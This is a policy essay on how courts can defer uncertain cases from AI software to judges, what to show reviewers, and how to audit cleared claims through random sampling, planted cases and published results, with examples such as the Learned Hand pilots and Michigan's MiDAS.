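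The 10% of judges who beat the algorithm had similar experience and political affiliations to the others, but were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. In a survey, they gave more weight to mental health, drug use and money, which the algorithm had no data on. The weaker judges gave more weight to race and other demographic factors. They were also more likely to overreact after hearing that a different defendant had committed a serious violent offence while on release.

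A person adds most when they know something relevant that isn't in the software's data and can use it well. A judge who gets a deferred file with no hearing, no phone call and no time to ask questions has little chance to do either. It also matters which judge receives the case, because judges differ greatly in skill, and a rule that only requires sending it to a judge doesn't account for this.

These studies also tested an easier task than deferral, because judges received recommendations on all sorts of cases, including simple ones, whereas a deferral system would give them mostly hard ones. Dyevre (2026) reviews the wider literature in *Man and Machine* and concludes that AI aids have had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions. That gives some reassurance about **automation bias**, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without enough checking. But a risk score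 is only a small part of what a judge considers at a bail hearing, while a finished draft ruling leaves the judge much less to add.

### Prediction sets and cited evidence

Software can also give the reviewer a set of plausible outcomes, as conformal prediction does. Saka cites work by Cresswell and colleagues in which people were more accurate with conformal sets than with sets of a fixed size that contained the truth equally often. The size of a conformal set indicates how hard the case is. Hullman and colleagues, whom Saka also cites, caution that giving reviewers prediction sets doesn't automatically improve their decisions. In the debt court, sets would hardly help, because there are only two outcomes and every uncertain set is "grant or refuse", which the judge already knows are the options. Sets might be more useful for a question with many possible answers, such as which of a dozen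 requirements a claim fails.

Worledge and colleagues tested more detailed help on undefended debt claims. In Los Angeles, defendants respond in only 6% of debt collection cases, and the court's staff check as many as 30,000 requests for default judgment a year. The audit of 188 cases, all brought by companies that buy unpaid debts, found that 4% had defects that should have prevented judgment, such as a claim filed too late. In 10%, mismatched amounts should have reduced the judgment, and 32% had errors that the debt buyer should have corrected before judgment. The court had rejected none of a random sample of just over 90 requests, although six had defects serious enough to prevent judgment.

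The Default Assistant, built on OpenAI's GPT-4.1, checks seven requirements. For each one, it finds relevant passages and confirms that the quotations are in the file before writing a recommendation that cites them. The reviewer can see each quotation highlighted on the original page.

Sixty-six law students had 80 minutes of training and then reviewed 12 cases each, with up to 10 minutes per case. Half the reviews came from students who had the assistant. The table shows how often the students were right on four of the requirements, along with the assistant's accuracy.

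| Requirement | Students alone | Students with assistant | Assistant alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last payment date and time limit | 78% | 88% | 87% |
| Balance when the lender wrote off the debt | 86% | 95% | 94% |
| Defendant's address | 85% | 92% | 89% |
| Amounts match the original complaint | 90% | 91% | 93% |

Averaged over all seven requirements, the assistant raised accuracy by 5.3 percentage points and cut the time spent on each requirement by about a quarter. It helped most where students had to search many pages for a fact, probably because checking a highlighted date is quicker than finding one.

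Students caught most of the assistant's mistakes, but they also accepted some on cases that students working alone got right. The results on serious defects are less certain than the averages, because only 11 cases should have failed outright. Students working alone rejected 73% of these and students with the assistant rejected 82%, a difference of one case. Much of the overall improvement came from fewer false alarms.

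The students who worked without AI also did far better than the court had, but they had an explicit checklist and more than twice as long per case. The comparison is unfair to staff who have to clear thousands of files, but it suggests that a court might gain a lot from a checklist and a few more minutes per case before it buys anything. The trial couldn't show how well the assistant would work at four minutes per case, when people may check fewer citations.

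### Is an assisted judge safer than a machine?

Some legal scholars reject the common assumption that software that assists a judge is obviously safer than software that decides alone. They argue that reviewers overlook software's stranger mistakes because they expect it to make the kinds of mistakes people make. Reviewers also pay less attention the longer a system seems reliable, and judges who mostly check drafts get out of practice at deciding cases themselves.

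The argument is strongest on which software a court is willing to buy. Suppose a court would let software decide claims alone only if it got no more than 3% wrong, but accepts a 9% error rate from software that drafts orders, because a judge will sign each one. The judge then has to catch two-thirds of the errors to bring the rate down to 3%. If the judge catches only a third, 6% of orders are wrong. Because it relied on the judge's review, the court has adopted software it would never have trusted to decide alone, and the judge takes the blame for the software's mistakes.

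Defenders of AI assistance can point out that reviewers don't approve everything. Judges in Wisconsin often rejected the recommendation, and the law students corrected most of the assistant's errors. An overworked court may also be a fairer comparison than a careful judge. If staff already approve nearly every request, even a modest tool could prevent some bad judgments. A judge who signs an order can also be made to explain it, whatever the error rate, although that is worth little if the judge hasn't read the file.

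The critics are right that assistance isn't safer by definition, but the evidence doesn't show that it is generally more dangerous either. Its safety depends on how many errors reviewers catch, which a court can measure before relying on them. The critics propose dividing the work so that either software or a judge does each task entirely. Deferral with no draft divides the work this way case by case. The judge decides the deferred claims from scratch, and the court has to admit that it has delegated the cleared ones to software.

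Sometimes human review doesn't happen at all. In July 2025, federal judges in Mississippi and New Jersey withdrew rulings that contained false quotations and other serious errors. In letters that Senator Chuck Grassley published that October, Judge Henry Wingate of Mississippi said a law clerk had used Perplexity to help draft the ruling, and Judge Julien Neals of New Jersey said an intern had used ChatGPT. Both said the drafts had gone out before their usual checks. These cases are good evidence that a court shouldn't assume a check took place just because its procedure includes one, though they reveal little about how well judges catch AI errors.

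As far as anyone knows, few incidents of fabricated citations involve judges. *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (Cheong, Liu and colleagues, 2025) cites a tracker that listed 1,345 such incidents by April 2026, 16 of them involving judges. But the tracker counts incidents that courts identified, and courts have more reason to look for invented cases in a lawyer's brief than in their own rulings.

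### What to put in the handover

A reviewer can receive a deferred case with a full draft, with only the file, or with something in between. Showing the draft saves time, and the construction arbitrator's human reviewer gets one in every case. But showing it is a strange choice for deferred cases, where the draft is most likely to be wrong.

Withholding all of the software's output from the judge wastes useful work, because the software may already have found the page that matters. Worledge and colleagues cite an experiment with 206 law students in which highlighting parts of legal complaints cut reading time by 30% with no measurable loss of quality. AI summaries alone improved neither speed nor quality. This suggests giving the judge the relevant passages but not the predicted outcome. A court that also wants to use the draft could have the judge record a provisional decision before opening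 it, though that takes longer.

The handover should also include the software's reason for deferring. A judge can't act on "Confidence 71%", whereas "unclear whether the $20 payment restarted the time limit" identifies the question to resolve. Research that Worledge and colleagues cite has found that free-form explanations can make people rely more on wrong recommendations. Explanations that let people check the evidence can reduce this. The reason should therefore point to the relevant page without arguing for an answer.

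A list of missing facts is useful for the same reason. The judge can order the lender to produce a missing document without first reading the whole file to find the gap. But the judge may wrongly treat the list as complete. In Afane and colleagues' tests, even the checklist method overlooked about one incomplete case in ten.

If vulnerability flags go to a support officer instead of the judge, each of them needs a different handover. Suppose the $2,400 claim includes the late $20 payment, and the defendant's short reply mentions a hospital stay. The court could split the handover like this:

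| | Judge | Support officer |
|---|---|---|
| Reason | Unclear whether the $20 payment restarted the time limit | Reply mentions a hospital stay |
| Where to look | Account history, page 14 | Reply, second sentence |
| Still missing | Any written acknowledgment of the debt | Whether the defendant can take part, and what help they want |
| Withheld | Predicted outcome and draft order | Predicted outcome and draft order |

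The judge can still read the reply, because it is part of the case, but doesn't get a label suggesting that the defendant is ill. The officer can arrange help without having to form a view on the debt.

Separate routes also reduce the judges' workload. Judges would read the 2,000 uncertain files, which would take all 1,000 hours they have. Support officers would handle the 1,350 flagged claims, which would take another 450 hours at 20 minutes each. Some of those claims would go back to a judge, for instance where the officer doubted the defendant's capacity, so the court would still be slightly short of judges' time, but much less than if judges read everything.

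For the 270 claims on both lists, a judge may rule on Monday, before an officer reaches the defendant on Thursday. The software also has to hold the other 1,080 flagged claims, which are otherwise ready to clear, until an officer has dealt with them. Otherwise the court order would be made before the flag reached an officer.

### When there is no flag

Reviewers also draw conclusions from the absence of a flag, whether or not the court intends them to. Before the debt court had its detector, one file in 20 involved a vulnerable defendant. Among the 8,650 files that the detector doesn't flag, about one in 87 does. Staff who find nothing in file after file will search less carefully.

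A person who receives the case may also feel less responsible for what they miss. Albright, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, studied bail decisions made with and without an algorithm's recommendation. In borderline cases, a lenient recommendation raised the number of lenient decisions by 30 to 40 percent. In *Who decides?*, a plain-language account of this research in Kentucky, McKay (2025) notes that adding recommendations changed judges' decisions even when the algorithm's predictions stayed the same. Albright's explanation is that a recommendation makes a mistake less damaging for the judge, who can point to it if something goes wrong.

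An unflagged file could give a court clerk the same kind of cover, since a clerk who overlooks a mention of a psychiatric ward can say that the detector missed it too. This is an inference from bail decisions, where the algorithm made an explicit recommendation. A missing flag may have a weaker effect.

The harm could easily go unnoticed in the court's overall figures. Suppose that careful staff would notice 200 of the 500 vulnerable defendants (40%) without any software. The detector finds 400. If staff read the remaining files just as carefully, they find 40 of the other 100, for a total of 440. If they start skimming and find only 10, the total is 410. That is still more than twice as many as without the software, so the detector looks like a great success, but 30 people miss out on help they would have received if staff had kept reading carefully.

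Hiding the flags until staff have read each file would prevent this, but the court would lose most of the time it hoped to save. Stating more precisely what an unflagged file means would take less staff time. If the defendant sent a reply, the screen can show "reply checked for signs of illness; none found", so the clerk at least knows that the detector checked for nothing else. If the defendant never replied, it should show "no reply to check", because a blank space would make that defendant look the same as one who had written to say that everything was fine.

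## Checking the cases that were never deferred

The debt court has a record of its software's mistake when a judge disagrees with it on a deferred claim. But when the software wrongly clears a claim, the order goes out and nobody reads the file again. At the 90% threshold, the court's records therefore show that the software was wrong on 690 of the 3,000 claims it deferred, or 23%, but not whether its error rate on the other 7,000 is 3% or 10%.

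Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues (2017) named this difficulty in *The Selective Labels Problem*. A label here is the recorded outcome of a case, and earlier decisions determine which cases get one. Their main example is bail, where a court can't learn whether a defendant would miss a hearing unless a judge releases that person. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) points out that medicine has the same difficulty when only some patients get the definitive test.

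*Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) gives an example from lending. If loan officers approved a loan that the software would have refused, the repayment record shows who was right, but there is no repayment record if they refused a loan that the software would have approved.

Statisticians can often correct for lopsided records by giving rarer cases more weight, but this only works if every case had some chance of being labelled. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) argues that this condition can rarely be safely assumed, because some cases look so easy that nobody ever checks them. A complete, undefended debt claim with an AI confidence score of 99% is one example.

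A judge in the debt court can still read a cleared claim to check it, which takes about half an hour, whereas researchers who study bail cannot find out what would have happened if a jailed defendant had been released.

### Who appeals

A court cannot rely on appeals alone to reveal the mistakes. In Michigan, the agency reversed 85% of the computer's fraud findings that nobody had appealed.

Britain's Personal Independence Payment, a disability benefit, provides more evidence, although officials, not software, decide the claims. Claimants who disagree with a decision must ask the department to reconsider it before they can go to a tribunal. *The cost of not getting Personal Independence Payment decisions right* (2024) reports that about one in five claims made in 2019/20 ended with a changed decision at one of these stages. But only 46% of claimants whose awards were unchanged after reconsideration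 between 2013 and 2020 went on to appeal, according to *Reforming Benefits Decision-Making* by the law reform charity JUSTICE. The charity worries that some of the others had good claims.

Illness seems to be one reason people stop before appealing. Disability Rights UK cites government research in which many disabled people didn't appeal because of ill health, stress or lack of faith in the result. DWP's *Experiences of PIP applicants who received zero points at assessment* (2024), based on interviews with 29 people, found that those who were appealing tended to be "both confident and capable of making an appeal". DWP's *Understanding PIP Applicant Experiences* (2025) followed 40 applicants with mental-health conditions or neurodiversity. Nine dropped out before the second interview, some because they felt too unwell, even though it was a paid half-hour conversation by phone or video, which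 is much less demanding than an appeal.

The interview studies can't show how much less often ill people appeal than healthy people, because the studies are small and nearly everyone who claims PIP is ill or disabled. Some challenges also never enter the statistics. CPAG's *Mandatory Reconsideration in 2024* (2024) describes a man who asked in writing for a reconsideration. The department phoned him, read out its reasons and told him the decision wouldn't change, but it didn't register his request.

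If appeal rates differ between groups, the number of appeals can fall while the number of errors rises. Suppose one version of the debt court's software makes 200 wrong orders, and 10% of the people affected appeal. The court hears 20 appeals. The next version makes 300 wrong orders, mostly against people who are ill, and only 2% appeal. The court now hears six appeals, so the new version looks like an improvement if it is judged by the number of appeals.

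This weakens a reassuring result from Pakistan. La Gaceta's *La IA puede acelerar el trabajo jurídico* describes a study of 1,559 judges, some of whom received an AI assistant and training. The researchers estimated that the programme helped a district close more cases, and they found no increase in appeals per case. But that doesn't establish that the rulings were equally good.

A successful appeal is still a useful lead. If a defendant wins because a late $20 payment didn't restart the time limit, the court can search its cleared claims for other late payments.

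### A random check, step by step

To measure its error rate, the court has to pick the cases itself.

1. **Draw the sample.** Each week, a program picks cleared claims at random, including the ones with the highest confidence. The court holds those orders back for a few days, so that it can correct any mistakes before they do harm.
2. **Hide the output.** Staff remove the prediction, score and draft, and mix the files with deferred ones so that judges can't tell which are which. A judge who knows that the software has cleared a claim may be inclined to agree.
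3. **Decide the claim afresh.** If the judge's answer differs from the software's, a second judge decides the claim without being told either answer.
4. **Sort the disagreements.** A wrong outcome, a missing document and an overlooked illness have different remedies.
5. **Act on them.** The court corrects the order, looks for similar claims, and raises the threshold or stops clearing that type of claim if there are too many errors.

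*Is This Evidence Decision-Critical?* (2026) used a similar check on a research dataset of paired cases that differ in one piece of evidence. Three reviewers each examined the same 400 pairs, drawn at random from 6,913. They worked separately and without access to the AI models' judgments, then discussed their disagreements.

Reviewers also need evidence that the software didn't have, and Michigan's investigators had none. In the debt court, someone should phone or visit at least some of the sampled defendants, because rereading a file won't reveal a hospital stay that it doesn't mention.

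Gibbs, Tibshirani and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing*, turned spot checks into a continuous procedure. People review every case below the threshold and a random share of those above it, and each error they find moves the threshold. The aim is to limit the share of all the software's errors that escape review. Suppose the court will let 10% escape and spot-checks 5% of the claims above the threshold. If s is a step size that the court chooses, then

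after an error below the threshold, it falls by s × 0.10

after an error in a spot check, it rises by s × (1 − 0.05 − 0.10) / 0.05 = s × 17

The second step is much larger, mainly because each error found in a spot check represents about 20 errors above the threshold. If s is 0.001, one spot-check error would raise a threshold of 90% to 91.7%.

Gibbs and colleagues prove that the expected share of errors that escape is within (1/s + 1/0.05) / n of the target, where n is the expected total number of errors. They assume that reviewers catch every error in the cases they check, but they assume nothing about what the cases are like. With these settings, the top of the fraction is 1,020. The debt court's software makes about 900 errors a year, so guaranteeing a result within five percentage points of the target would take nearly 23 years. This is a worst-case limit, and they got good results in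 tests on data labelling and on screening requests to chatbots. But a court with few errors can rely more easily on a plain random sample.

### What a clean sample proves

At the court's relaxed threshold, it defers or flags 3,080 claims, and the other 6,920 go through without anyone reading them. Suppose judges check 300 of these and find no errors. If the true error rate were p, the chance of such a clean sample would be

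(1 − p)^300

If 1% of the orders were wrong, the chance of finding no errors in the files checked would be about 5%. The court can then say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 1%. Dividing 3 by the number of files checked gives roughly the same limit. There could still be up to about 69 wrong orders among the 6,920.

A real sample would probably contain errors. If judges found nine in 300 cases, the best estimate of the error rate would be 3%, but the true rate could plausibly be between 1.4% and 5.6%.

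The sample shows far less about vulnerable defendants. The detector missed 100 of them, and if a fifth of their claims went to a judge anyway because of uncertainty, about 80 remain among the 6,920 that were never deferred. The table gives the highest error rates that would still be plausible if the sample contained no errors.

| Files checked, no errors | Highest plausible error rate, all claims | Vulnerable defendants expected in the sample | Highest plausible error rate for them |
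|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 1 | 95% |
| 300 | 1% | 3 | 63% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 12 | 22% |
| 2,500 | 0.1% | 29 | 10% |

Checking 300 files at half an hour each takes 150 hours, which is a lot for a court whose judges have only 1,000 hours a year. Checking 2,500 files would take 1,250 hours. The figures for vulnerable defendants also depend on the court being able to identify them, which usually means contacting everyone in the sample.

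The court can find more of these cases by sampling more heavily where it expects them to be. Suppose 40 of the 80 are among 700 claims in which the post office returned a letter. By checking about 500 of those files, the court could expect to find 29 of the 40. It would have to give these files less weight when estimating the overall error rate, and it would still know little about the other 40 people.

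A first round of checks can show where to look next. *Who Is the Regression About?* (2026) describes an audit of 650 LinkedIn records labelled by the AI model Qwen. Blind readings suggested that Qwen had missed about 21 records for every one it had wrongly marked, so the method called for checking unmarked records next. If a court's detector had a similar pattern of errors, a court that reviewed only the flagged cases would miss most of those errors.

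### Tests that don't affect anyone's case

Before the court lets the software clear any claims, it can run the software silently for a few months. Judges decide every claim as usual, and the software saves its predictions in a file they can't open. This avoids the selective-labels problem, because every claim has a judge's decision, including those the software would have cleared. But a silent trial can't show how people will behave once they see the software's output. As D'Amour notes, nobody can observe how the same official would decide the same case both with and without AI. Measuring the software's effect on decisions takes a randomised trial, like the one on bail in Wisconsin.

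Planted cases help test for problems that are too rare for a random sample to catch reliably. Staff can copy an old claim and either remove the proof that the papers reached the defendant or add a sentence about a psychiatric ward. They then send it through the system with the final order blocked. If the software defers all of 60 such claims, its true miss rate for claims like these is probably below 5%. Invented signs of illness may be too obvious, so staff should adapt sentences from real letters, with personal details removed.

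The court should also keep a fixed set of decided claims and rerun the model on them whenever the supplier updates it. Suppose an update changes the outcome of 90 claims out of 3,000, correcting 45 and getting 45 wrong that were previously right. The error rate stays the same, but judges can read the 90 claims to see whether the new mistakes have something in common. After a change in the law, someone has to correct the answers in the test set before the next run, or the test will count applying the old rule as correct.

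Outsiders can judge any of this only if the court publishes it. A useful report would give the number of claims cleared, how many of those the court sampled and how, what the reviewers could see, the errors by type, and the version of the software. It should also list any groups that were too small to measure.

### The Learned Hand pilots

Two California courts are testing Learned Hand, an AI tool that combines models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. It summarises motions (requests for a ruling), does legal research and drafts rulings. These details come mainly from CalMatters' *California Judges Are Testing a New AI Clerk* (2026), which drew on contracts and emails.

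| | Los Angeles | Riverside |
|---|---|---|
| Users | Six civil judges and their research attorneys | Seven civil and probate attorneys |
| Cost | About $314,000 | $10,000 |
| Main work | Research, summaries, draft tentative rulings | Research memos, no draft tentative rulings |
| Possible expansion | Criminal, family and probate cases | Undecided |
| Evaluation disclosed | Quarterly, method not described | No set criteria for expansion |

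The Los Angeles pilot began in February 2026 and runs into early 2027. The Los Angeles Times article *AI pilot program in L.A. County courts will help judges craft rulings* (2026) reports that judges must review and edit a draft before adopting it. The software therefore clears nothing by itself, but a judge who receives a confidently worded draft has no more warning of a hidden mistake than the debt court has when a claim is cleared.

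The contract also allows the tool's use on criminal motions to exclude evidence and on motions from convicted people seeking relief. The court confirmed that the contract would permit its use on petitions under California's Racial Justice Act, which lets people challenge a conviction or sentence as racially biased, but said this hadn't begun. In Riverside, the company's founder, Shlomo Klapper, proposed starting with a common civil motion and then expanding quickly. For criminal cases, the court suggested those with the largest paper records, such as death-penalty petitions. A summary of a long file saves the most time but also takes the longest to check.

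The Los Angeles court says it tests the tool on motions that judges have already decided, which is sensible, although the contract also allows testing on live cases. The court says it holds the tool to the standards it applies to law clerks, such as accurate research and sound analysis. It hasn't explained how it measures these, how many motions it has tested or what result would justify moving into criminal cases. Klapper said in Learned Hand's announcement of the partnership that the court had put the company through "a rigorous evaluation", but the announcement included no results. When CalMatters reported in May, the company had not published its own tests for accuracy and bias. Neither the court nor the company appears to have published any results since. The legal-software company Clio has announced it is buying Learned Hand, according to Law360's *Legal AI Co. Clio Acquires Judiciary-Focused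 Learned Hand*.

Appeals are unlikely to fill the gap. Both courts' policies require disclosure only when AI has written an entire document, and neither court would tell CalMatters whether the parties know about the tests. Someone who loses a motion might therefore appeal without knowing that AI had summarised the evidence.

Courts could publish how often a judge's decision differs from the AI's draft, and which turns out to be right, without revealing anything confidential. To measure this, a judge would decide the outcome of each motion in a random sample before reading the draft.

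### One system or many judges

Klapper argues that people can test his system, which he considers an advantage over human judges, though he doesn't claim that it is free of bias. Caputo (2026), in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, makes a similar argument about government agencies. A single evaluation of an AI system can often support many decisions, so the cost of oversight grows more slowly than the number of cases. Caputo proposes that agencies keep a dossier on each system's purpose, tests and versions, and go through a new legal process when an update in effect changes the rule the system applies. Courts would then defer to agencies that had audited their systems properly.

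The numbers support this argument. If 40 judges shared the debt court's 6,920 cleared claims, each would decide 173, so the court couldn't check 300 files from any one judge. If software decides all the claims, 300 files are enough to test it. The software can also redo 3,000 old claims every time the law changes, which nobody could ask of 40 judges. Once the court finds a fault in the software, one correction fixes it for every later claim.

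But an undetected fault also affects every claim of its kind. Suppose the software always gets the late-payment rule wrong, and 20 cleared claims a year depend on it. All 20 defendants would lose. If judges decided those claims instead and a quarter of them made the same mistake, about five defendants would lose, and the conflicting rulings might alert somebody. A random sample of 300 claims has about a 41% chance of missing all 20. Central testing therefore works well for common errors, but the court needs planted cases to find rare ones.

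Using the same tool in many courts makes this worse. Stanford Law School's *Shlomo Klapper* lists the Michigan Supreme Court among Learned Hand's users, along with courts in ten states serving more than 20 million people. The Michigan court uses the tool to review requests for permission to appeal. If a trial court and the court above it relied on the same tool, both could make the same mistake, and the appeal would be a weaker check than it looks.

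The case for central systems holds only if somebody tests them. MiDAS was a central system with fixed rules, which should have made it easy to audit. If 85% of its fraud findings were wrong from the start, a random sample of 30 in the first month would have contained about 25 wrong ones. Reviewers could have identified the errors by getting weekly wage records from employers and asking claimants what they had meant to do. Instead, the software went on making automatic findings for almost two years.
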